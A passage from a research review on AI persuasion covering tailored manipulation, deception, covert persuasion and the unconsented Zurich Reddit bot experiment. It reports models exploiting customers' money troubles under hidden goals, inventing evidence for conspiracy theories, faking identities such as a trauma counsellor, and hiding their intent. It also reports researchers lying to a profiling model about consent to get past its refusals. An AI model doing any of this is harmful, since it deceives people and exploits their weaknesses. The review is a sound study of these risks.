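Something like this may explain why accurately tailored messages did worse than generic ones on two of the four issues in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment. Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalization can also go wrong when a charity appeal seems to address a different sort of person, because it may then feel less relevant than a generic appeal. They think correct personalization raised more money in their second experiment because the human writers were addressing their own demographic group. In the first, the writers had to address several groups and correct personalization didn't help, so knowing facts about a reader evidently doesn't guarantee knowing how to write for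 them.

A developer could avoid many of these losses by testing the AI with and without each kind of data and keeping only what helps. For a system tuned this way, it is roughly true that more information can't hurt, at least on average, but it may not help either. If one attribute already captures most of the differences between people, as it seemed to in the video ad experiments, an AI that has read a year of someone's messages may persuade them no better than one that knows which party they support.

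## Tailored manipulation and why experiments stop short of it

An AI that has read a year of someone's messages could use them to choose better arguments, but also to find out what they fear and when they are too tired to think clearly. According to the third premise, an AI that exploited those weaknesses would persuade people more than one that kept to honest argument, and the manipulation would work better if it were tailored to the individual.

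### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Rational persuasion works only if its facts and reasons hold up when a person examines them, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning. In their manipulation study, Akbulut and colleagues count both exploiting a bias and misrepresenting the facts as manipulation. Deception is manipulation that deliberately gives someone a false belief. Shen and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, as hidden influence that exploits vulnerabilities in a person's beliefs, desires or emotions.

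King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts an AI that gives someone facts for a healthcare decision with one that frightens them into a decision that harms their health. These two cases are easy to tell apart, but manipulation is harder to identify when the AI says nothing false.

Suppose Nadia has told her assistant that she has slept badly since a break-in. An AI campaigning for more police tells her that burglaries on her street rose by 40% last year, which is true, because they went from five to seven. Choosing this fact because Nadia cares about burglary is not manipulative in itself, and a good human canvasser would do the same. But if the AI leaves out the counts so that she will think her street has become dangerous, it is deceiving her, even though the statement is true. If it gives the counts but picks the topic because fear will stop her from thinking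 about anything else, that is arguably manipulation too, although an honest persuader might have sent the same words.

If the AI claimed to be a retired police officer who had once been burgled too, that would be deception even if all its arguments about policing were sound. AI accounts in the University of Zurich's Reddit experiment also used invented identities. To find out whether the false story persuaded her, researchers would have to give other people the same arguments without the story.

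Finally, the AI might send Nadia the same honest message it sends everyone, but at two in the morning, just after she has written that she has nobody to talk to. If it chose that moment because she would be less able to weigh the argument, it is manipulating her. Nobody could tell this from the message itself, so a study that looks for manipulative language would miss it.

A practical test for tailored manipulation is whether the AI uses a person's weakness as a reason to do what the AI is promoting. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to 15 language models acting as customer-service assistants. In one scenario, an airline customer very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without a hidden goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. When instructed to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's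 tight finances as a reason to take it, although they are a reason to take the larger sum.

Twelve of the 15 models exploited customers' distress or money troubles. When the nine open-source models were simply told to promote one option, the rate of exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was no issue. For distress, the gap was 6.7 points. Having nobody to talk to made no difference. Models can evidently tailor manipulation, at least crudely, without being told to. But no real customers took part, so the results don't show whether such manipulation works.

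### Nine studies with invented products

Akbulut and colleagues studied manipulation in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Some participants read one-sided information cards, and the rest had a conversation of at least five turns with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which tried to move them towards a randomly chosen position.

The chatbot had two versions. Both had a hidden goal, but only one had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, or blaming an out-group. The other had instructions not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

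The policy questions were real. Americans discussed work requirements for Medicaid, for example, and Britons discussed whether private schools should lose a tax break. These experiments therefore tested manipulation on actual political beliefs. Much of the rest was fictional:

- In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition or give part of a bonus, $3 in the US, to a campaign group. The groups did not exist, and participants could not leave the browser window to check.
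- In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between two invented funds. They could then stake a real $1 bonus on their choice, which they believed could grow to $2 or shrink to 50 cents.
- In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial lasting up to seven days.

Afterwards, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what had really happened, then took a compulsory quiz to check that they understood.

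The researchers cite the Belmont Report against inducing real harm, and they looked for harms well below the "significant harm" needed for the EU's ban on manipulation to apply. Nobody could lose savings or become ill by following the chatbot's advice.

### What instructions to manipulate changed

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The table shows the percentage of people who changed their views, calculated from the published counts. "Strengthened" means someone moved at least halfway from their starting score to the end of the scale they already favoured. "Switched" means they crossed the midpoint to the side the cards or chatbot supported.

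| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to manipulate | Significant difference between chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |

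On public policy, the extra manipulation made no clear difference. But the 95% interval for the difference in switching was about −2 to +10 percentage points, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect. The two chatbots also did not differ significantly in how often they got people to sign petitions, seek advice or commit money in any of the three areas.

The health results look like the best evidence that manipulation works, but the instructions to manipulate may simply have made the chatbot more forthcoming. The researchers suspect that safety training made the model stick closely to its instructions on health, which may have made the conversations dull. Participants rated the health chatbot given only a goal as less knowledgeable than the one told to manipulate (2.78 against 3.32 on a five-point scale). The researchers counted manipulative techniques only in the policy conversations,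 so we can't tell how often the model used them when discussing health.

More manipulation did not consistently mean more persuasion. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacks on an out-group and attempts to make people doubt the information around them were associated with more. These are only correlations. For example, a chatbot might resort to guilt because someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

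The difference between the chatbots was also modest. The one told to manipulate used a manipulative technique in an average of about 1.5 out of five replies, and the other in about 0.4. These figures are uncertain because another language model did the counting. It was right on about 95% of a set of clear examples, but agreed with human labellers on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

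The researchers also ran conversations with simulated participants, and they note that the model could behave more adversarially in these than was acceptable with people. When instructed to manipulate, it used a manipulative technique in 64.5% of its replies to simulated participants, a higher rate than with real ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences in how the two groups behave. Still, their remark about acceptable behavior shows that ethics limited how hard the model could push real people.

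The researchers also acknowledge that an online experiment is necessarily removed from real settings and that theirs involved no real-world harm. King writes that the results "do not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". According to King, Google DeepMind is still exploring how to ethically test manipulation in conversations that involve deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence. This supports the first premise, since the company names ethics as a difficulty in testing manipulation under those conditions.

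### Whether lying helps

In one part of their study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues told a large open-source model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the standard instruction to focus on facts and evidence, but this difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.157).

The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so this was a weak test of whether lying persuades. The study as a whole provides better evidence. After accounting for how many claims an AI made, the researchers found no sign that making more false ones increased persuasion.

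Lying made much more difference in experiments on conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. When GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 0–100 scale. The increase was 4.6 points in a separate experiment that required it to use accurate arguments.

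Part of this drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy and often argued against it. When it did as instructed, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, so permission to lie accounted for roughly a third of the persuasion. The model could achieve the rest with mostly true statements, selected or arranged to suggest a false conclusion, as in the example of Nadia's street.

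The difference in how much the lying changed helps reconcile the two studies. The truth requirement cut the share of clearly false claims from 22.8% to 5.9%, a far larger change than Hackenburg and colleagues achieved. An AI also probably gains more from lying about conspiracy theories than about policy. About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so an honest advocate had few true arguments to make, whereas most policy disputes have true and relevant arguments on both sides.

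MIT's ethics committee deemed the conspiracy experiments exempt. The consent form warned that some information might be inaccurate, and a second chatbot later corrected the false claims, after which people believed the theories less than they had at the start. Ethics rules evidently allow an AI to lie about things people half-believe, provided that researchers can repair the damage. To avoid getting participants to spread conspiracy theories, the researchers asked them to write mock social media posts instead of real ones.

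### The missing combination

To test the third premise fully, researchers would need four versions of the same AI. The table gives examples of experiments on political beliefs that tested each kind. "Honest" here means only that nobody told the AI to mislead or manipulate people.

| | Honest | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic** | The AI without personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues | The policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues; the AI told to fabricate in Hackenburg and colleagues |
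| **Tailored** | The AI with personal information in Hackenburg and colleagues | No clear test |

Let GH and TH be the persuasive effects of the generic and tailored honest AIs, and GM and TM those of the manipulative ones. The extra benefit of tailoring manipulation, beyond the benefit of tailoring honest arguments, is

(TM − GM) − (TH − GH).

In the invented example from the start, GH was 8 points and TH was 9. Suppose generic manipulation is no better than honest argument, so GM is also 8. If TM is 9, tailoring helps manipulation and honest argument equally. If TM is 14, tailoring helps manipulation by 5 points more. The other three results are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine which is true.

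No published experiment seems to have measured TM on real political beliefs in a way that isolates the tailoring, but several come close.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing tailored manipulation. In the experiment, 233 people discussed imaginary purchases or emotional problems with GPT-4o. The manipulative versions received information about each participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that go with them. In the emotional scenarios, such as a conflict with a friend, people shifted to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with a manipulative AI and 12.8% with a neutral one.

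The neutral AI had the same information about users' traits, so the difference between the two AIs doesn't show what tailoring added. The neutral AI also tried to help the user, so the two were arguing for different choices. An AI that honestly argued for the harmful option might have shifted many people too. A third AI, which had both a hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, did no better than the one with only a hidden goal (41.5%).

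To protect participants, the researchers screened out people with mental or physical health conditions. Among those who remained, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to shift to harmful options in the financial scenarios. If vulnerability does make people easier to manipulate, excluding the most vulnerable probably made the measured effect too low.

The study by Shen and colleagues also combined profiles with harmful hidden aims, but it concerned everyday advice, not politics. The conspiracy experiments gave the AI what each participant had written about the theory, which is a shallow sort of tailoring, and included no version without that information.

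Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, used political issues, such as statehood for Puerto Rico. Their 835 participants read texts tailored to their demographics and to a personal value they had described. The most effective texts came from models trained first on conspiracy websites, to stop them refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. These texts shifted people's views about three times as much as a neutral text did. But every AI text was tailored, so the study did not compare tailored AI texts with untailored ones. The models also had no instructions to exploit anyone's weaknesses. The researchers say the study needed no ethics review because it only used questionnaires, although participants read texts written to change their political views.

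### Does manipulation add little, or has nobody tested the strong kind?

This evidence may mean that manipulation adds little to facts. Instructions to manipulate made no clear difference on public policy, and a list of psychological tactics did not help the AI that Sabour and colleagues tested. In the study of 707 issues, facts and evidence were more persuasive than every other strategy. Tactics may even make an AI's motives easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the AI with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the AI that had only a hidden goal.

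The other reading is that manipulation is powerful mainly when it exploits something specific about a person. Someone making a generic appeal to fear has to guess what people are afraid of, and a wrong guess may just annoy them. An AI with information about Nadia's break-in could appeal to that fear directly, and could avoid techniques it has seen her recognize and resent.

The evidence supports the first reading for generic manipulation in ordinary policy arguments, where an AI has plenty of true things to say. It doesn't support extending that conclusion to false beliefs, as the conspiracy experiments show, or to manipulation that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, which hardly any experiment has tested. The second reading also lacks direct support. People might be more suspicious of an AI that brings up their private troubles, and the small gains from tailoring honest arguments give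 no particular reason to expect large gains from tailoring dishonest ones.

Some people are easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues compared people who heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory with people who heard it argue against one. They estimated that the gap in belief between the two groups was 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions. These results could help a manipulator decide whom to approach, but not which kind of manipulation to use on them.

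Cost doesn't explain why nobody has looked for a large benefit from tailored manipulation. Comparing four averages instead of two doubles the number of people needed in each group. If attitudes change with a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting an extra benefit of 5 points takes

2 × 15.7 × (20 / 5)² ≈ 500 people per group,

or about 2,000 in total, which is fewer than took part in the conspiracy experiments.

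A review board might well approve a mild experiment on tailored manipulation. Participants could agree to be misled. The AI could then argue about a policy they don't feel strongly about, using false urgency or social pressure chosen to suit their personalities. A second chatbot could correct any false claims afterward. Caution may explain why this experiment hasn't been run, or researchers may not have tried.

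An experiment that exploited grief, addiction or despair would be much harder to justify. A debriefing can fairly easily correct a false claim about burglary, but it may not undo the distress of having an AI use a recent death to win an argument. Researchers would also normally exclude the people most likely to be distressed. If tailored manipulation works mainly on those people, an experiment that an ethics board would approve could find almost no effect.

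## What happens when people do not know they are being persuaded

According to the fourth premise, people are harder to persuade when they know that someone is studying them or trying to change their minds, so experiments on informed volunteers find too small an effect. To test this, we have to be specific about what people don't know. Suppose Tom writes on a forum that his town should scrap its bus lanes, and a stranger replies with an argument for keeping them. Tom may not know that:

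- the reply is part of a study;
- an AI wrote it;
- the writer wants to change his mind;
- the writer used information about him, such as his old posts.

Researchers can recruit willing participants without telling them that they are talking to an AI, what its purpose is or, within limits, what information it has been given about them. If researchers hide the study itself, they cannot get informed consent.

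Different kinds of ignorance could have different effects. Someone who knows about the study may report a change of mind to please the researchers, which would make the measured effect too large.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without users' knowledge or consent. On this Reddit forum of almost 4 million users, people post an opinion and others argue against it. A poster who reconsiders can award the persuasive comment a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous summary of the results, reports that the researchers commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478 of them, leaving out posts that later disappeared from the forum.

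The system worked in five steps:

1. A language model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to a generic AI, a personalized AI or an AI trained on comments that had won deltas, which imitated the community's style.
3. For the personalized AI, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred five attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
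4. The AI drafted 16 replies, and a model acting as judge chose one through a knockout tournament.
5. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

| Source of the reply | Share of replies that won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
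| AI in the community's style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The AI's lead over human users attracted the most attention, but it is hard to interpret. The figure for humans covers direct replies of all kinds, including careless ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts. The AI's accounts also posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

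*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9% of them and appealed to supposed first-hand experience in 64.7%. Jaidka and Ahmed also found that 46.1% of comments "targeted" an identity, but they counted references to groups such as teenagers or American tourists, so this figure does not measure how many comments were tailored to the reader.

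The released comments aren't labeled with the version of the AI that wrote them, so we can't tell whether the personalized AI invented identities to suit particular posters, or how much the false identities helped to persuade people.

### How much the five attributes added

Personalization raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers' summary doesn't give the size of each group, but three equal groups would have had about 159 posts each. The standard error of the difference would then be

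√(0.180 × 0.820 / 159 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 159) = 0.043,

or 4.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +10 points. Personalization could have made the AI much more persuasive or much less, and this experiment would probably not have shown it.

The researchers would have needed about 15,700 posts in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points. Collecting them at a rate of 478 usable posts every four months would have taken 22 years, even if the researchers had dropped the community-style AI.

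The deleted posts are another problem. Random assignment makes the groups comparable only if deletion was unrelated to which AI replied. If some people found the personalized replies unsettling and deleted their posts, the remaining posts would make personalization look better than it was.

The published rates imply roughly 70 successful replies among the analysed posts. But The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, so about half of the deltas may have come from outside the analysis. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* criticizes the researchers for not controlling for deleted posts, trolls and other bots.

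### The ethics committee and the aftermath

In April 2024, an ethics committee at the University of Zurich considered the plan as one of four related studies. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In non-binding advice, the committee told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum bans undisclosed AI content, so the researchers could not have run this experiment without breaking its rules.

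The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, after collecting their data. The moderators told users about the experiment in April. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), their announcement, says that the ethics committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it again. If so, no ethics committee reviewed the use of personalized arguments, the part of the experiment most relevant here.

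Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers. The university issued a formal warning to the principal investigator but initially defended publication, saying the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. The researchers then decided not to publish. They also apologized and permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

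The university later distanced itself from the experiment. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the study began, and that nobody at the university was working on it when it took place. Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation at that point. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

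Ethics rules didn't prevent this experiment, which counts against the first premise. But the outcome probably makes that premise more accurate for later research. A team that wants to repeat the study now has to expect stricter review, anger from the platform and results it may never be able to publish.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers who secretly deployed AI bots in a Reddit forum defended their experiment by arguing that studies with consent can't simulate how people behave "when unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be with a malicious persuader (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). They also objected that earlier studies relied on artificial settings and often on paid participants. They considered their own study low-risk because a person checked the comments and the forum exists for people who want to hear arguments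 against their views.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". It also quotes Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, who worried about the forum. If members can no longer trust that they are debating with people, they may stop taking part. That would harm the whole community, and an assessment of the risks to each participant could miss it.

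The moderators said they would have refused permission. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on unsuspecting users. The OpenAI example doesn't fully answer the researchers, because a downloaded discussion can't show whether a new argument would change the poster's mind.

The bioethicist Samia Hurst took a more moderate position in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Hurst would allow research without consent under conditions much like those in the US regulations, including that no other method can answer the question. Participants would also have to be able to withdraw their data afterwards.

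Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher working in a school needs the school's. Given the moderators' position, that requirement alone would have kept the experiment off r/ChangeMyView. Having an AI pose as a trauma therapist would probably also have kept the study from being classed as low-risk, although Hurst admitted that a committee might not have foreseen this.

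If the researchers only wanted to hide the AI's aim, they could have recruited volunteers instead and concealed that aim from them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) later did this with a chatbot that covertly argued with participants for weeks. But volunteers would not have been enough if the researchers needed people who didn't know that any study existed.

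### What removing consent left untested

The Zurich researchers did not get consent, but they still used shallow profiles. A hundred posts and comments might mention a divorce, a fear of crime or an argument that once changed the poster's mind. The personalized AI received none of these details unless they were in the post it was answering. According to 404 Media, the profiling model had to choose from six age bands and label people's politics as progressive, conservative, centrist or unknown, and only location was free text.

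The researchers also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent, so it should "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns", possibly to stop it from refusing. They used coarse categories, but evidently not because they had promised participants to collect nothing more.

The generic AI could read the post, in which people explain their opinion. This is the lowest level of profile depth, and much the same information as the AI had in the first round of the study of 707 issues. The 1.2-point gain therefore came from adding five guessed attributes to the poster's own explanation. Some guesses may have been wrong, but the summary doesn't include the number.

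Another limitation is that every poster was equally unaware. The fourth premise concerns the difference

(personalization effect when people are unaware) − (personalization effect when people are aware).

The Zurich experiment compared personalized and generic AI comments only among people who did not know about the AI or the profiling. Without a group who knew, it can't show whether secrecy made either kind of comment more persuasive. Results from ordinary experiments can't provide that comparison, because they measure persuasion in points on an attitude scale, while the Zurich experiment counted deltas, which r/ChangeMyView users award to comments that change their view.

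The people in the experiment knew that anyone who replied would try to persuade them, because the forum's rules require every direct reply to challenge the post. They had invited these challenges, so they may also be easier to persuade than most people.

The heart-rate study by Wei and colleagues and the political ad study by Carrella and colleagues gave no clear sign that personalization depends on hiding the use of personal data, but neither was a strong test.

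### Not knowing that the speaker is an AI

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue against COVID-19 conspiracy theories that participants believed. They told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker, but gave the chatbot the same instructions in both cases. Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the AI label and 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% interval 2.6 to 9.2). Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

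The researchers excluded 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that their partner was human. These people may have been more suspicious in general, and the researchers could not identify and exclude similar people from the AI-label group. But the excluded participants resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, so the exclusions may not explain much of the difference.

In an earlier experiment, Boissin and colleagues used a very similar method with conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no meaningful difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when the topic is their health, or that they have become warier of AI since then. If wariness is growing, hiding the AI may become more useful to a persuader.

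There is good evidence that simply labelling a chatbot as an AI does little to change how persuasive its political arguments are. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot based on GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). A control group saw no label. A second group saw a card saying the chatbot was an AI, plus a banner throughout the conversation. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it.

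The label probably made no difference because 98–99% of people in every group recognized the chatbot as an AI anyway. The experiment shows that the label is redundant in an obvious chatbot conversation, but not what would happen if people mistook the AI for a human, as they apparently did on Reddit. The Zurich researchers report that no forum user voiced suspicion of their accounts. Reddit itself was better at spotting them and hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks, according to Ho.

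### Not knowing what the AI wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label and also told them that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it must not reveal its goal. The card also quoted part of the instructions. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. Compared with the AI label alone, the extra disclosure reduced the shift by 6.8 points (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

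People who knew the conversation was meant to persuade them silently argued back more and found it more manipulative. They weren't noticeably angrier, and they didn't leave early. The estimated effect of disclosing the aim was negative for all 60 policies, though the researchers had chosen policies on which AI had previously been especially persuasive.

This is the best evidence for the fourth premise because it concerns actual attitudes on real political questions, but two complications work in opposite directions. People learned from the disclosure both what the chatbot's goal was and that it would hide that goal, and they may have reacted partly to the deception. A notice saying only that a campaign wanted to persuade them might have had a smaller effect. But even the control group knew that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, and people without that hint might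 have moved further than 12.6 points.

The chatbot had no profiles of participants, so the experiment measured how disclosure changes the persuasive effect but not how it changes the personalization effect. If disclosure halved the persuasive effect of both the generic and personalized AIs in the opening example, they would move people by 4 and 4.5 points instead of 8 and 9, and the personalization effect would fall from 1 point to 0.5. An experiment that told people the AI's aim would then find half the gain from personalization that a system could get without disclosing its aim.

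The disclosure could also shrink the personalization effect by more than half if it made people especially suspicious of arguments that seemed made for them. If it made both AIs less persuasive by the same number of points, the effect would not shrink at all. Testing this would require a generic and a personalized AI, each with and without the disclosure. None of these experiments included all four versions.

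**Even if disclosure halves the personalization effect, this is a poor reason to double the results of existing experiments.** Rauchfleisch and Jungherr copied their chatbot's instructions, including the one not to reveal its goal, word for word from the study of 707 issues. The 0.43-point gain in that study therefore probably comes mostly from people who had not been told the AI's aim. Many of them may have guessed it, but so may many users of a real campaign chatbot.

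### When hiding weakens the persuader

Secrecy can also limit what an AI is able to do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly designated one in five books as "sponsored". Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

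| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

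Nobody had warned the people in the 61.2% group that the chatbot was promoting anything. It persuaded openly only in that it had no instructions to be subtle.

The share was 61.2% without the warning and labels and 55.5% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change, calculated from the published standard errors, is roughly −12 to +1 percentage points, so a moderate effect is still possible. The comparison is also slightly less reliable because the researchers ran the two versions in separate studies a few weeks apart.

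Disclosure seems to have mattered much more in the political experiment than in the shopping one, possibly because participants in the political experiment were told what the chatbot would argue and how, whereas shoppers can't learn from a "Sponsored" label that the chatbot will talk down the other books. Shoppers also may not have cared much which book they got, while people asked about a policy often have an opinion to defend.

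Telling the chatbot to hide its intent reduced its influence far more than warning the shoppers did. About 20% of people would have chosen a sponsored book by chance. The chatbot exceeded this by 41 percentage points when it was not told to hide its intent and by 21 when it was, so concealment halved its influence. To avoid notice, the chatbot made its descriptions of sponsored books only 29 words longer than those of other books, down from 67, and mostly stopped giving the other books flat, perfunctory descriptions.

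The chatbot also personalized less when it was instructed to be subtle. Without that instruction, it tailored its pitch to the shopper more often for sponsored books than for others, by 65 percentage points. With it, the gap was 33 points. A persuader that must stay hidden may therefore have to give up some tailoring, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise suggests. However, the chatbot changed several techniques at once, so we can't tell how much of the lost influence came from the drop in personalization. A more capable model might also learn to tailor its advice without making it obvious.

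Shoppers could keep their chosen book or take a dollar instead, and they made this choice again after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the warning. Most people who had first chosen the book over the dollar still kept it. Revealing the sponsorship reduced the chatbot's influence much less than the chatbot's attempts to avoid detection did.

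## What deployed systems have that experiments lack, and the reverse

The fifth premise is that nothing else about real use cancels the gains from richer data, manipulation or secrecy. Deployed systems have advantages no experiment has matched, such as months of contact with the same person. But researchers have the advantage of paying people to listen.

### What assistants remember

In April 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, not only on the facts it had saved about them. Google and Anthropic gave their assistants similar features that year. Some companies also use conversations for advertising. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which posts and advertisements they see, except for what they said about politics, religion or health. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and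 said that advertisers would not see conversations or influence answers. These limits are company policies and can be changed.

Regular use may also make people more willing to confide in an AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers asked participants beforehand whether they would choose an AI or a human to talk to about personal issues, and found that the support shifted people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. If daily use makes people more likely to choose the AI, an assistant can collect more personal information without anyone asking for it.

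Campaign chatbots know much less about people but are starting to collect information. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that text American voters, record what they care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Campaigns can receive full transcripts, and most states don't require them to tell voters they are texting an AI.

### Repeated contact and constant testing

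An assistant can return to a subject many times. Suppose each conversation moves someone by e points, and a share k of the accumulated change survives until the next one. After many conversations, the total change is

e + ke + k²e + … = e / (1 − k).

If 40% of the change survives between monthly conversations, the total effect is 1.67 times that of a single conversation. The generic AI from the opening example would move people by 13.3 points instead of 8, and the personalized one by 15 instead of 9. The personalization effect would grow from 1 point to 1.7, but the personalized AI would still be only 12.5% more persuasive than the generic one. Its relative advantage would increase only if it learned from each conversation what to try next. This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which favors the AI.

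Companies can learn from other users too. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting an improvement of 0.1 points takes

15.7 × (20 / 0.1)² = 628,000 people per group,

if attitudes change with a standard deviation of 20 points. No university could afford this, but hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. A company could find twenty such improvements and gain 2 points if they added up.

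Companies mostly observe clicks, purchases and whether people come back, and they rarely ask users to rate a policy from 0 to 100. Constant testing improves whatever a company measures, so an assistant tuned to keep people talking might avoid political arguments altogether.

### What a paid participant provides

In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure. The participant has agreed to talk, the researchers have chosen the topic, and the AI can start arguing at once. In the study comparing AI with expert persuaders, the median conversation lasted 14 minutes, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

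Experiments also usually leave out opposing persuaders. If two generic AIs argue opposite sides with an effect of 8 points each, and the effects simply add up, they cancel out. If personalization raises one AI's effect to 9 points, the net effect is 1 point in its favor. Competition can therefore eliminate most of the persuasive effect and leave the personalization effect intact, unless the rival personalizes as well.

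The persuader and the participant in an experiment are strangers, which probably makes the measured effects too low. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. Chen and colleagues predicted in 2025 that chatbots would very likely become more persuasive as users came to trust them.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Kalla, one of the researchers who made that prediction, has since run an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

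The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

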